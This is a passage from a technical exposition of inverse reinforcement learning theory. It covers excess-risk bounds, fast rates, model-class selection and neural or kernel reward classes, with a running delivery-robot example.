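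with probability at least $1-\delta$. If the five classes add one feature at a time, setting $q=5$ covers all of them. With 1,000 trajectories the right-hand side is about 52, so the excess risk of the reward that minimises the repaired loss is at most about 105. Reaching a tenth of the range takes about 6,500 trajectories, roughly half of what the best bound for the original loss requires.

The features still need comparable scales. A reward of $-0.01(a-1)^2$ has a mean gradient of only 0.02 at the operator's target speed, although it is maximised at the same wrong speed as $-(a-1)^2$. Any bound with a tolerance above 0.02 therefore does not exclude it. The reward $+a^2$ also remains compatible unless the designer knows the sign of the feature or examines second derivatives, as Metelli and colleagues do.

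Even a perfect estimate of the mean gradient helps only if the expert is at a stationary point of the return, and the robot's soft-optimal operator is not. In the mornings, the operator takes the park route 82% of the time under a reward that favours it by 1.5 points. The gradient is 0.22, so taking the park route more often would increase the return. For a softmax policy over two routes, the gradient is zero only if the reward values them equally. Adding the entropy bonus to the return before differentiating makes the gradient zero at the operator's true reward, provided that the analyst weights the bonus correctly.

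## Theory: excess-risk bounds for linear rewards under likelihood and worst-case losses

The likelihood and the worst-case return gap take more planning than the policy-gradient loss, but their guarantees concern the expert's behaviour directly.

### Matching feature expectations

Suppose the reward is a weighted sum of $d$ features, $r=w\cdot\phi$. The feature expectation $\mu(\pi)$ of a policy is the average total of each feature that the policy collects, discounted if the task has a discount factor. Because the reward is linear, the return is simply $w\cdot\mu(\pi)$. Abbeel and Ng (2004), in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, built an algorithm on this fact. For an expert policy $\pi_E$ and any weights of norm at most 1, the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality gives

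$$|w\cdot\mu(\pi)-w\cdot\mu(\pi_E)|\le\|\mu(\pi)-\mu(\pi_E)\|.$$

A policy whose feature expectations lie within $\varepsilon$ of the expert's therefore earns within $\varepsilon$ of the expert's return under every reward in the class, including the true one. The learner does not need to know the true reward, and Abbeel and Ng point out that their algorithm may never recover it. The textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) still gives this inequality as the reason for matching features instead of looking for the true weights.

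The analyst has to estimate the expert's feature expectations from $n$ demonstrations. Syed and Schapire (2007), in *A Game-Theoretic Approach to Apprenticeship Learning*, restate Abbeel and Ng's theorem for features between 0 and 1. With enough iterations, the return gap is at most $\varepsilon$ with probability at least $1-\delta$ if

$$n\ge\frac{2d}{\varepsilon^2(1-\gamma)^2}\ln\frac{2d}{\delta}.$$

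Solving for $\varepsilon$ shows that the error falls as $1/\sqrt n$. Syed and Schapire's theorem replaces $2d$ with a constant, which is 18 because the theorem requires a sampling error of at most $\varepsilon/3$. With a discount factor of 0.9 (so that returns cannot exceed 10), 95% confidence and a permitted gap of 1, the older theorem requires about 2,900 demonstrations for three features, and the newer one about 8,600. For 100 features, the older theorem requires about 166,000 and the newer one about 15,000. Syed and Schapire believe that their sample-size analysis also applies to the older algorithm.

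Matching the expert also means copying the expert's mistakes. The operator of the delivery robot averages 7.5 minutes and 2.55 close passes per trip, for a return of −5.02, while the best policy's return is −4.75. Syed and Schapire avoid this by assuming that the designer knows the sign of each feature's weight. They treat the problem as a game in which an opponent picks non-negative weights that sum to one, and the learner picks the policy with the largest worst-case advantage over the expert. In the robot problem, the solution is to take the park route every morning and on 12% of afternoons. This policy averages 0.18 fewer minutes and 0.18 fewer close passes per trip than the operator, so its return is 0.18 higher for any weights the opponent can pick.

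Both guarantees depend on the choice of features. *Apprenticeship Learning using Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Gradient Methods* (2012) objects that Abbeel and Ng implicitly assume a known scale for each feature. If the log recorded time in hours, a mismatch of six minutes would add only 0.1 to the distance between feature expectations but would still lose three points, because the operator's weight on time would be 30 per hour, far outside the permitted range. If the true reward is not linear in the features, Syed and Schapire's bound grows by $2\varepsilon_R/(1-\gamma)$, where $\varepsilon_R$ is the best linear reward's largest error over all states. With a discount factor of 0.9, this is 20 times $\varepsilon_R$, and more demonstrations do not reduce it.

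### The worst-case loss

Feature matching produces a policy, but choosing a reward class requires a risk for each reward. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour analyse the worst-case return gap,

$$\ell(r;\tau)=J^\star(r)-\sum_{t=1}^{T}r(s_t,a_t),\qquad J^\star(r)=\max_\pi\Big\{\mathbb E_\pi\sum_{t=1}^{T}r(s_t,a_t)+\beta\,\mathcal H(\pi)\Big\},$$

where $\mathcal H(\pi)$ is the expected sum of the policy's entropies over the steps. Minimising the average loss over rewards gives a min-max problem, since $J^\star$ already contains a maximum over policies.

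For linear rewards, minimising the loss amounts to feature matching. The derivative of $J^\star$ with respect to the weights is the feature expectation of the soft-optimal policy. If the minimum lies strictly inside the permitted range of weights, this expectation therefore equals the average features of the demonstrations.

The excess risk has a simple interpretation in terms of the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. Let $P_E$ be the expert's distribution over trajectories and $P_r$ the distribution that the soft-optimal policy for $r$ produces. The divergence $D(P_E\|P_r)$ is the average of $\log\big(P_E(\tau)/P_r(\tau)\big)$ over trajectories $\tau$ drawn from $P_E$. It is zero only if the distributions are the same.

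A single decision is enough to see the connection. By the softmax formula, $r(a)=V+\beta\log\pi_r(a)$, where $V$ is the best attainable value and $\pi_r$ is the soft-optimal policy. An expert with policy $\pi_E$ therefore has a return, with the entropy bonus, of

$$\sum_a\pi_E(a)\big(r(a)-\beta\log\pi_E(a)\big)=V-\beta\sum_a\pi_E(a)\log\frac{\pi_E(a)}{\pi_r(a)}.$$

The expert falls short of the best attainable value by exactly $\beta$ times the divergence. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour prove the same for longer tasks. If the expert's entropy is finite, it cancels from the comparison between rewards, which leaves

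$$L(r)-\inf_{r'\in\mathcal R}L(r')=\beta\Big(D(P_E\|P_r)-\inf_{r'\in\mathcal R}D(P_E\|P_{r'})\Big).$$

For a fixed $\beta$ (often called the temperature), a bound on the excess risk therefore limits how much worse the learned reward reproduces the expert's trajectories than the best reward in the class. The approximation error of 0.218 for the minutes-only class is a divergence of this kind.

### Why random transitions separate the two losses

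Over the whole population of demonstrations, the worst-case risk equals $\beta$ times the expected negative log-likelihood, so both losses have the same best reward. On a finite sample, they agree if the starting state and all transitions are deterministic. Otherwise they can differ, because the worst-case loss compares the demonstrations with an average over all possible trajectories, while the likelihood takes the observed states as given and measures only how probable the actions are.

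Suppose that a sample of 20 deliveries has 11 mornings and 9 afternoons, and that the operator took the park on 9 of the mornings and 2 of the afternoons. Maximum likelihood estimates the costs per minute and per pass at 0.50 and 0.46, close to the true value of half a point each. Minimising the worst-case loss gives estimates of 0.73 and 0.60, because this method assumes equal numbers of mornings and afternoons and so attributes the surplus of short trips to the operator's preferences.

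In this example the analyst can fix the problem by computing $J^\star$ with the observed share of mornings. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour show that the losses then coincide if all later transitions are deterministic. The problem is harder to fix when the randomness comes later, for example when traffic delays the robot halfway.

The worst-case loss is easier to minimise because it is a maximum of functions that are linear in the reward, which makes it convex. The likelihood loss can be non-convex, so a local search could stop at the wrong reward. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour construct a two-step problem with one random transition, in which the likelihood loss of a single trajectory is 1.29 under one reward, 1.48 under another and 1.64 halfway between them. They leave open whether any IRL algorithm under random transitions is both statistically optimal and computationally tractable.

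### The fast-rate theorem

According to Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour, earlier bounds on the excess risk fell as $1/\sqrt n$ and grew with the square of the horizon. Their Theorem 4.4 improves the rate to $1/n$ for the worst-case loss with linear rewards. It assumes independent demonstrations, a finite horizon, $\beta > 0$ and weights of bounded norm. The features summed from any step to the end must have norm at most $B_\phi$. The learner must also know the transition rule, since $J^\star$ depends on it.

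Let $w_\star$ be the best weights in the class and $H$ the matrix of second derivatives of the risk at $w_\star$. The remaining assumption is that the smallest eigenvalue of $H$, written $\lambda$, is positive, which means that every change in the weights changes the behaviour. A feature that counts completed deliveries would violate this, because the operator completes every delivery. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour show how to remove the directions in which changing the weights leaves the behaviour unchanged, and apply the proof to the rest.

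Let $\Sigma$ be the covariance matrix of the feature totals in the expert's trajectories. The effective dimension is $d_\star=\operatorname{tr}(\Sigma H^{-1})$. If $n$ is large enough, then with probability at least $1-\delta$ the fitted weights $\hat w$ satisfy

$$(\hat w-w_\star)^\top H(\hat w-w_\star)\le C\varepsilon_n,\qquad D(P_E\|P_{\hat w})\le D(P_E\|P_{w_\star})+\frac{C\varepsilon_n}{\beta},$$

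$$\varepsilon_n=\frac{d_\star\ln(1/\delta)}{n}+\frac{B_\phi^2\ln^2(1/\delta)}{\lambda n^2},$$

where $C$ is a numerical constant. (The published statement would allow a constant in front of $D(P_E\|P_{w_\star})$ as well, but the proof shows that it is 1.) For large $n$ the second term of $\varepsilon_n$ is negligible, and the error is proportional to $d_\star/n$.

In a well-specified problem with deterministic transitions, $d_\star=\beta d$, so the divergence falls in proportion to $d/n$. Random transitions increase $d_\star$ because they make the observed feature totals noisier without adding information about the expert. In the robot problem, with two weights and $\beta=1$, the random time of day raises $d_\star$ from 2 to 4.35. Minimising the worst-case loss would therefore take about twice as many deliveries as maximum likelihood to reach the same accuracy. In general, $d_\star$ is at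 most $B_\phi^2/\lambda$, even under misspecification.

The minimum sample size is, up to a constant,

$$\frac{B_A\ln(1/\delta)}{\beta\lambda}\max\Big\{\frac{B_Ad_\star}{\beta},\,B_\phi\Big\},$$

where $B_A$ limits how far the expert's action choices can move the feature totals from their expected values. It is at most $2B_\phi$ under deterministic transitions and $2TB_\phi$ in general, so a long horizon with random transitions can make the requirement very large. Even for the robot's single decision, the constants in the proof give a minimum of about 28,000 deliveries at 95% confidence.

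A second version of the theorem has no minimum sample size but multiplies the guaranteed error by a factor that grows with the permitted size of the weights. If the weights have norm at most 1, the factor is about 13, and the guaranteed error falls below 0.218, the approximation error of the minutes-only class, after about 5,000 deliveries. Classical large-sample theory predicts an average error of only 0.011 after 200 deliveries. The theorem is therefore more useful for showing how fast the error shrinks, and what that rate depends on, than for guaranteeing the error on a particular sample.

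### How curvature produces the faster rate

The uniform bounds in the earlier sections are typically of order $1/\sqrt n$. The new proof takes advantage of the form of the worst-case loss. The term $J^\star$ is the same for every trajectory, so the data enter only through the average features. If $\Delta$ is the error in those averages, then

$$\hat L(w)=L(w)-w\cdot\Delta.$$

The sample only tilts the true risk. Near its minimum the risk is roughly a quadratic bowl, $L(w_\star)+\frac12(w-w_\star)^\top H(w-w_\star)$. Tilting the bowl moves its lowest point by $H^{-1}\Delta$ and raises the true risk there by

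$$\tfrac12\Delta^\top H^{-1}\Delta.$$

The tilt $\Delta$ is of order $1/\sqrt n$, so the excess risk, which depends on its square, is of order $1/n$. Since $\Delta$ has covariance $\Sigma/n$, the average excess risk is $d_\star/(2n)$. The weights move further in directions where the risk is flatter, which is why $H^{-1}$ appears in the effective dimension $d_\star$.

The actual risk is not quadratic, so Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour have to bound how quickly its curvature can change. The second derivatives of $J^\star$ are $1/\beta$ times the second moments of the part of the feature totals that depends on the expert's choices, and the third derivatives are $1/\beta^2$ times the third moments. Because that part never exceeds $B_A$ in size, the third derivatives are at most $B_A/\beta$ times the second. This property, called pseudo-self-concordance, implies that moving the weights a distance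 $s$ changes the curvature by a factor of at most $\exp(B_As/\beta)$.

The curvature therefore stays within a factor of $e$ of $H$ inside a small ellipsoid around $w_\star$. The minimum sample size ensures that the fitted weights lie in this ellipsoid with high probability. A vector Bernstein inequality then bounds $\Delta$. The ellipsoid is smaller when $\beta$ is small, because slight changes in the weights can then flip the predicted choices.

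### A matching lower bound

Theorem 4.5 shows that no other method can improve on the rate for the weights in the well-specified deterministic case. An adversary may choose the expert's true weights $w_E$ from an arbitrarily small neighbourhood that the analyst knows in advance. For every estimator and every sufficiently large $n$, some choice of weights gives

$$(\hat w-w_E)^\top H(w_E)(\hat w-w_E)\ge\frac{c\,\beta d}{n}$$

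with probability at least one half. The proof places at least $8^d$ weight vectors in the neighbourhood, close enough together that $n$ trajectories carry too little information to tell them apart. An estimator with a smaller error would identify the right vector more often than this information allows.

The constant $c$ in the proof is about 0.00014, while the average error in large samples is $\beta d/n$. The lower bound therefore matches the dependence on $d$ and $n$, but the constants are far apart. Under random transitions the rates may not match either, because $d_\star$ can exceed $\beta d$.

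### What the bound means for a poor class

Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour emphasise that their upper bound holds under misspecification, but it compares the learned reward only with the best one in the class, which may be poor. The effective dimension of the minutes-only class is 1 if the weight can take either sign. The average estimation error is then $1/40=0.025$ after 20 deliveries, close to the 0.020 in the earlier sample. It falls to 0.0005 after 1,000 deliveries, but the divergence from the operator's behaviour is still about 0.218.

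Under misspecification, the best reward also depends on the conditions in which the expert worked. If 80% of the deliveries took place in the morning instead of half, the best minutes-only reward would have a penalty of 0.27 points per minute instead of zero, even with the same operator preferences. More data from either mix would only make the estimate of that mix's value more precise. This dependence is a problem for anyone who wants to use the reward in another environment.

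A small divergence does limit the loss of return. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour cite a bound from Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, for an unknown test reward whose total lies between 0 and $B$. Let $h^2$ be the squared Hellinger distance between the two trajectory distributions, a measure of difference that never exceeds the KL divergence. Up to constants and logarithms, the expert's return exceeds that of the learned policy by at most

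$$\sqrt{v\,h^2}+B\,h^2,$$

where $v$ is the variance in the expert's return that comes from the expert's own choices.

If the divergence falls as $1/n$, the square root makes the return gap fall as $1/\sqrt n$, the same rate that Abbeel and Ng obtained. For example, a policy that takes the park on 80% of mornings instead of 82% has a divergence of about 0.001 from the operator's morning behaviour but loses 0.026 points per morning trip. Halving the two-point difference would divide the divergence by four but the lost return only by two. The $1/\sqrt n$ term disappears only if the expert's choices cause no variation in return. The $1/n$ rate does carry over to the return with the entropy bonus included. In the well-specified case, the learned policy's shortfall in this quantity is $\beta$ times a divergence that also falls as $1/n$.

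The older approach still has an advantage when the expert is not soft-optimal. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour extend the feature-matching guarantee to policies with an entropy bonus. If the test reward is in the class, the return gap is at most

$$\beta\,\Delta_{\mathcal H}+2\sup_{r\in\mathcal R}\big|\hat J_E(r)-J_E(r)\big|,$$

where $\Delta_{\mathcal H}$ is the largest possible difference in entropy between two policies, $J_E(r)$ is the expert's expected return under $r$, without the entropy bonus, and $\hat J_E(r)$ is its average over the demonstrations. No reward in the class has to reproduce the expert's behaviour. An operator who makes irregular mistakes may fit no soft-optimal policy, but the guarantee still applies if minutes and close passes are what matters. It does not apply to the minutes-only class, since the true reward lies outside it.

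### Choosing among three classes

An analyst can use the $1/n$ rate to compare classes of different sizes. In the well-specified deterministic case, the average excess risk is $\beta d/(2n)$, and dividing by $\beta$ gives an average excess divergence of $d/(2n)$. Suppose three classes have 5, 20 and 100 features, and their best rewards have divergences of 0.08, 0.01 and 0 from the expert. The table shows each divergence plus $d/(2n)$.

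| Class | Approximation error | Total, 50 demonstrations | Total, 200 demonstrations | Total, 10,000 demonstrations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 features | 0.08 | **0.130** | 0.093 | 0.080 |
| 20 features | 0.01 | 0.210 | **0.060** | 0.011 |
| 100 features | 0 | 1.000 | 0.250 | **0.005** |

The smallest class is best with 50 demonstrations, the middle one with 200 and the largest with 10,000. The best class changes at about 107 and 4,000 demonstrations. These figures are only an illustration. The smallest and middle classes are misspecified, so their average error is $d_\star/(2\beta n)$, which can be larger or smaller than $d/(2n)$.

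The rate strongly affects when to switch classes. Uniform bounds often give penalties that scale like $\sqrt{d/n}$. With that penalty in place of $d/(2n)$, the analyst would move to the middle class after about 1,000 demonstrations and to the largest after about 306,000. Between 4,000 and 306,000 demonstrations, the analyst would be using a class that is too small.

The approximation errors are unknown in practice, and the empirical risk makes large classes look better than they are. In the quadratic approximation, the empirical log-likelihood loss of the fitted weights is on average $d/(2n)$ below that of the best weights, and their true loss is on average $d/(2n)$ above it. Adding $d/n$ to the empirical loss corrects for both. The result is Akaike's information criterion, a standard rule for choosing among statistical models, which has the same form as SRM. For the worst-case loss, the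 same calculation gives a penalty of $d_\star/n$, which also covers misspecification and random transitions. The analyst can estimate $d_\star$ from the covariance of the observed feature totals and the curvature at the fitted weights.

Akaike's penalty corrects the average error but lacks the high-probability guarantee of an oracle inequality. If a larger class adds one irrelevant feature, the criterion selects the larger class about 16% of the time, however large the sample. The extra prediction error is only of order $1/n$, but the selected features are not a reliable list of what the expert cares about.

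### When to learn a reward and when to copy the policy

Whether IRL learns from fewer demonstrations than behavioural cloning depends mainly on the dimensions of the reward and policy classes, even though IRL uses a model of the environment and cloning does not. Foster and colleagues analyse cloning by maximum likelihood. For a well-specified policy class in which action probabilities are proportional to the exponential of a weighted sum of $d$ features, they obtain a squared Hellinger distance of order $d/n$. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour obtain the same rate for a $d$-dimensional reward class under deterministic transitions.

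IRL is therefore preferable if a few reward weights explain behaviour that would take many parameters to describe directly. Suppose the operator works from 10 depots, 24 hours a day, and chooses between two routes each time. An unrestricted policy has a separate probability for each depot and hour, 240 in total, while the reward still has two weights. With 10,000 deliveries, the average divergence is about 0.012 for cloning and 0.0001 for maximum-likelihood IRL, provided the analyst knows the minutes and close passes for every route.

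Cloning is better if the behaviour is simple but the reward class cannot produce it. For example, an operator might usually follow the route recommended on a screen, whatever its length or number of pedestrians. A policy with one parameter can describe this habit, but no reward based only on minutes and close passes will reproduce it.

Cloning is a special case of the min-max method. If the candidate rewards are $\beta\log\pi(a\mid s)$ for the policies $\pi$ in some class, each policy is soft-optimal for its own reward. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour prove that minimising the worst-case loss over these rewards is equivalent to cloning, even on a finite sample with random transitions. Any gain from IRL therefore comes from choosing a different and, ideally, smaller reward class.

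Knowing the transitions can help in another way when actions are continuous. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour cite a result by Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025) showing that, in the worst case, errors grow exponentially with the horizon for methods that ignore the dynamics and return smooth policies. Feature matching avoids this compounding if the true reward is in the class and the demonstrations estimate its return accurately. These conditions are hard to meet for a designer who is unsure about the features.

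IRL also requires more computation. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour describe a method that alternates between updating the reward and updating the policy, with an optimisation error of order $1/\sqrt K$ after $K$ rounds. Matching the statistical rate of $1/n$ would take on the order of $n^2$ rounds under their bound, or a million rounds for 1,000 demonstrations if we ignore constants.

Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour also adapt the analysis of cloning to maximum-likelihood IRL. Their bound requires no minimum sample size and, in the well-specified deterministic case, matches the fast-rate theorem up to logarithmic factors. Under misspecification, it depends on the largest ratio between a trajectory's probability under the expert and under the best reward in the class. This ratio can be infinite even when the average log-ratio is small. The general form of the bound requires only that the reward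 class have suitable covering numbers, so it could also apply to some kernel and neural-network rewards.

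## Theory: kernel and neural-network reward classes

The error bounds for linear rewards grow with the number of features, so they don't help with a neural network that has more weights than the log has steps, or with a kernel method, which can use infinitely many features. Most theorems for such classes instead use covering numbers to measure their size.

### Covering numbers in place of dimension

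For linear rewards, such as the robot's grid of weights, the logarithm of the covering number grows roughly in proportion to the number of features. *Minimax Optimal Online Imitation Learning via Replay Estimation* (2022) covers the weight vectors of norm at most 1 with at most $(2\sqrt d/\varepsilon+1)^d$ points. Halving $\varepsilon$ adds only about 0.7 per feature to the logarithm, so a theorem can use a very fine cover without loosening its bound much. For example, *Near-Optimal Second-Order Guarantees for Model-Based Adversarial Imitation Learning* (2025) makes its cover of the reward class finer in proportion to the number of trajectories.

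Smooth functions without a fixed formula are much harder to cover. Suppose a function depends on $m$ state variables between 0 and 1 and has smoothness $\alpha$, which roughly means that its first $\alpha$ derivatives are bounded. Inside a cell of width $h$, a polynomial approximates it to within about $h^\alpha$. An accuracy of $\varepsilon$ therefore requires about $\varepsilon^{-m/\alpha}$ cells of width $\varepsilon^{1/\alpha}$. The logarithm of the covering number grows at the same rate as the number of cells. With smoothness 2, halving $\varepsilon$ multiplies this logarithm by 4 for four state variables and by 1,024 for twenty.

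### Fitting the policy first

Belomestny, Naumov and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical analysis of Inverse Entropy-regularized Reinforcement Learning*, avoid searching over rewards. They first estimate the expert's policy by minimising

$$-\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^N\ln\pi(a_i\mid s_i)+\Omega(\pi)$$

over a class $\mathcal F$ of policies, and then compute a reward from the estimate $\hat\pi$. Here $N$ counts single state-action pairs, and $\Omega\ge0$ is a penalty that the analyst chooses. The first step is behavioural cloning, so the size of the policy class, not of a reward class, determines the estimation error.

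The theorem requires every policy in the class to give every action a probability of at least $p_{\min}$. It also requires the logarithm of the class's covering number at accuracy $\varepsilon$ to be at most $D\ln(\Lambda/\varepsilon)$ for some constants $D$ and $\Lambda$, where $D$ acts as a dimension.

Let $\mathcal K(\pi)$ be the KL divergence of a policy's action probabilities from the expert's, averaged over the states that the expert visits. Theorem 4.5 is an oracle inequality for this divergence. With probability at least $1-\delta$, and up to a numerical constant,

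$$\mathcal K(\hat\pi)\lesssim\Bigg(\sqrt{\Delta}+\sqrt{\frac{C_N\,t_{\mathrm{mix}}}{N}}\Bigg)^2,\qquad \Delta=\inf_{\pi\in\mathcal F}\{\mathcal K(\pi)+\Omega(\pi)\},$$

$$C_N=\Big(D\ln\frac{1+\Lambda N/t_{\mathrm{mix}}}{p_{\min}}+\ln\frac{\sqrt{2\chi_0}}{\delta}\Big)\Big(\ln\frac1{p_{\min}}+2\Big).$$

The constant $\chi_0$ is 1 if the log starts from the expert's long-run distribution over states and actions, and larger otherwise.

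The mixing time $t_{\mathrm{mix}}$ accounts for dependent data. It is the number of steps after which the distribution of the expert's state and action barely depends on where they started. The earlier theorems avoided dependence between steps by counting whole deliveries. Belomestny and colleagues use one long trajectory and a version of Bernstein's inequality for Markov chains, which treats $N$ dependent steps roughly like $N/t_{\mathrm{mix}}$ independent ones. For example, a log of 100,000 steps with a mixing time of 200 is equivalent to about 500 independent observations.

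If the class contains the expert's policy and there is no penalty, $\Delta$ is zero and the divergence falls as $1/N$, up to a logarithmic factor. The proof gets this rate by comparing each policy with the best one in the class. The random error in that comparison depends on the variance of the log-ratio of the two policies, which is at most a constant times the sum of their divergences from the expert, so the error is small when both policies are close to the expert.

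Under misspecification, expanding the square gives a cross term proportional to $\sqrt{\Delta\,t_{\mathrm{mix}}/N}$, so with a fixed approximation error the excess falls only as $1/\sqrt N$. The linear fast-rate theorem still gives a rate of $1/n$. The hidden constant could also multiply $\Delta$, which would leave an excess even with unlimited data, but solving the quadratic inequality in the proof exactly avoids this by giving $\Delta$ a coefficient of 1.

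The constants in the proof are large. Suppose the operator of the delivery robot has the usual two weights, each between 0 and 1, and that every delivery is an independent state-action pair. It then takes about 500,000 deliveries to guarantee a divergence below 0.218, the approximation error of the minutes-only class. The linear theorem that has no minimum sample size required about 5,000.

### A penalty that does not choose the class

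The inequality resembles the bound that Qu and colleagues proved for structural risk minimisation (SRM), but the two minimise over different things.

| | SRM with the gradient loss | Penalised maximum likelihood |
|---|---|---|
| Loss | Size of the policy gradient | Divergence from the expert's actions |
| Minimum taken over | All $C$ classes | One class |
| Approximation term | Lowest risk in each class | Lowest divergence plus penalty |
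| Complexity term | $4P_j$, of order $1/\sqrt n$ | Of order $D\,t_{\mathrm{mix}}\ln N/N$ |
| Confidence term | Of order $\sqrt{\ln(C/\delta)/n}$ | Of order $t_{\mathrm{mix}}\ln(1/\delta)/N$ |
| Data | Independent trajectories | One dependent trajectory |

In SRM, each class has its own complexity term, but here $D$ describes the whole of $\mathcal F$. If small and large networks are pooled into one class, $D$ must be large enough for the largest network, even if the penalty leads to a small one. The penalty appears only in $\Delta$, where it can raise the bound but never lower it, so a penalty of zero gives the best bound. A penalty may still help in practice, for instance by stabilising the fit, but it only regularises within a class.

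The proof could support a selection theorem. At one point it drops the term $-\Omega(\hat\pi)$. If $\Omega$ were a sufficiently large multiple of each class's own complexity term, the dropped term would cancel the estimation error of whichever class the method selects. Splitting $\delta$ among the classes, as SRM does, would then give

$$\mathcal K(\hat\pi)\lesssim\min_j\Big\{\inf_{\pi\in\mathcal F_j}\mathcal K(\pi)+\frac{C_{N,j}\,t_{\mathrm{mix}}}{N}\Big\},$$

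provided that all the classes share the same $p_{\min}$.

### From the policy to one canonical reward

Many rewards are compatible with the estimated policy, including $\beta\ln\hat\pi(a\mid s)$, where $\beta$ is again the weight of the entropy bonus. For any function $f$ of the state, adding $f(s)$ to this reward and subtracting the discounted expected value of $f$ at the next state gives another compatible reward. Belomestny and colleagues choose the $f$ that minimises the mean square of the resulting reward over the expert's states and actions. This least-squares problem has exactly one solution, and they call the resulting reward the canonical reward.

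The robot problem has a single decision and therefore no next state, so the canonical reward is the log-probability of a route minus the average log-probability under the operator's policy. In the morning it is 0.27 for the park and −1.23 for the street, and in the afternoon the two values are swapped. The 1.5-point differences are correct, but the canonical reward doesn't show that the operator's returns are lower in the afternoon. It also assigns no value to a new route, whereas the two-weight reward would give −5.0 to one that took seven minutes with three close passes.

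Choosing the reward by least squares keeps the error analysis short. The canonical reward is an orthogonal projection of $\beta\ln\pi$, and a projection cannot make an error longer. It follows that the squared error of the estimated canonical reward, averaged over the expert's states and actions, is at most

$$\beta^2\Big(\ln\frac1{p_{\min}}+2\Big)\mathcal K(\hat\pi).$$

The bound for the exact projection has no horizon factor, but computing that projection requires the transition rule and the expert's long-run distribution. When these are unknown, Belomestny and colleagues approximate the transitions with $p$ basis functions and solve the resulting equations step by step on a second expert trajectory.

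Their bound for the computable version is far weaker. One term includes a factor of $(1-\gamma)^{-4}$, which is 10,000 at a discount factor of 0.9, and a constant that depends on the basis but is always at least $p^8$. A larger $p$ improves the approximation of the transitions but increases this constant. With smoothness 2 and four state variables, the bound for the exact projection falls as $N^{-1/4}$, while the bound for the computable reward falls no faster than $N^{-1/68}$, even with the best $p$. The algorithm may do much better than this bound guarantees.

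### How smoothness sets the rate

Theorem 4.8 applies the oracle inequality to neural networks. It assumes that $Q(s,a)$, the value of each action including what follows, is a function of smoothness $\alpha$ whose size and derivatives stay within a limit $G$. Sparse networks with ReLU units, which output the larger of their input and zero, can approximate such a function to accuracy $\varepsilon$ with about $\varepsilon^{-m/\alpha}$ nonzero weights. The squared approximation error is then of order $\varepsilon^2$, and the estimation error is of order $\varepsilon^{-m/\alpha}/N$. Balancing the two gives a squared reward error of at most

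$$G^{\frac{2m}{2\alpha+m}}\Big(\frac{\beta^2|\mathcal A|\,t_{\mathrm{mix}}}{N}\Big)^{\frac{2\alpha}{2\alpha+m}},$$

where $|\mathcal A|$ is the number of actions, up to constants, logarithms and a smaller confidence term. The table shows how many times more data it takes to divide the squared error by ten.

| State variables | Smoothness 1 | Smoothness 2 | Smoothness 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 32 | 18 | 11 |
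| 4 | 1,000 | 100 | 16 |
| 10 | 1,000,000 | 3,200 | 32 |
| 20 | 100 billion | 1,000,000 | 100 |

For a linear class, the factor would be ten in every row. The theorem requires the smoothness to hold for $Q$, which depends on both the reward and the transitions. If a robot loses 20 points the moment it crosses a kerb, its $Q$ has a jump and the theorem does not apply.

The analyst also has to know $\alpha$ and $G$ in advance, because they determine the size of the network. Belomestny and colleagues set the penalty to zero in this theorem and use one class for each sample size. A selection penalty would allow the size to be chosen from the data.

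No estimator can improve much on this rate. The proof of the lower bound, Theorem 4.10, adds small bumps to the expert's preferences. A bump of width $h$ can be at most about $Gh^\alpha$ high without violating the smoothness condition, and only a fraction $h^m$ of the data falls inside it. If $h is small enough, the data contain too little information to show which bumps are present, so any estimator gets a fixed share of them wrong. The resulting error depends on $N$, $G$, $\beta$ and the number of actions in the same way as the upper bound, but it does not include the mixing time. The lower bound also applies to estimating the reward that corresponds to a fixed function $f$, so it does not directly rule out a faster rate for the canonical reward.

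### Inverse reinforcement learning as classification and regression

Least squares is a convenient way to single out a reward, but a designer may have more useful information, such as the reward for doing nothing. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) uses such information as a constraint. For each state $s$, the designer chooses a reference distribution $\nu$ over actions and specifies the average reward $c(s)$ under it. With $\beta=1$, the GenPQR method then finds the only compatible reward that satisfies the constraint.

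The first step is classification, which means predicting the expert's action from the state. It gives an estimate $\hat u$ of $\ln\pi$. The second step solves the equation

$$Q(s,a)=\hat u(s,a)-c(s)+\gamma\,\mathbb E\Big[\sum_{a'}\nu(a'\mid s')\,Q(s',a')\Big]$$

by repeated regression. Each round computes the right-hand side from the previous estimate of $Q$ and fits a new function to the results. The reward is then

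$$\hat r(s,a)=\hat Q(s,a)-\sum_{a'}\nu(a'\mid s)\,\hat Q(s,a')+c(s).$$

In the robot problem, suppose the analyst knows that the street is always worth −5.5. With the street as the reference action, the formula gives $1.5-5.5=-4.0$ for the park in the morning and $-1.5-5.5=-7.0$ in the afternoon, which are the operator's actual returns. If the analyst had set the street's value to zero instead, the formula would have given 1.5 and −1.5 for the park.

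None of this is necessary for comparing policies in the expert's environment. All compatible rewards give the same difference in value between any two policies there, so the analyst can use $\ln\hat\pi$ as the reward. The constraint matters when the dynamics or the discount factor change, or when someone wants to interpret the reward itself.

The error bound is the error of the regressions plus a multiple of the error in $\hat u$. The multiple depends on how well the expert's actions cover the reference actions. With a discount factor of 0.9, it is 10 if coverage is perfect and at least 910 if the reference is a single action that the expert takes 1% of the time. A rare reference action is therefore a poor choice even if its reward is known exactly.

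A more detailed version of the bound has three sources of error. The first is stopping the regressions early. This error is multiplied by $\gamma$ in each round, so with $\gamma=0.9$ about 0.5% of it remains after 50 rounds. The second is the error within each round, which comes from finite data and from functions that the regression class cannot represent. The third is error in the policy, which has an additional factor of $\sqrt{2/p_{\min}}$ for converting divergence into error in the log-probabilities. This factor is about 14 when $p_{\min}=0.01$, and the inequality Belomestny and colleagues use for the same conversion would reduce it to 2.6.

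Moving to a larger regression class in a nested sequence can increase the approximation error, which cannot happen in SRM. The error is zero only if the class is complete, meaning that evaluating the right-hand side of the equation for $Q$ at any function in the class gives another function in the class. A larger class has more functions whose updates it must also contain.

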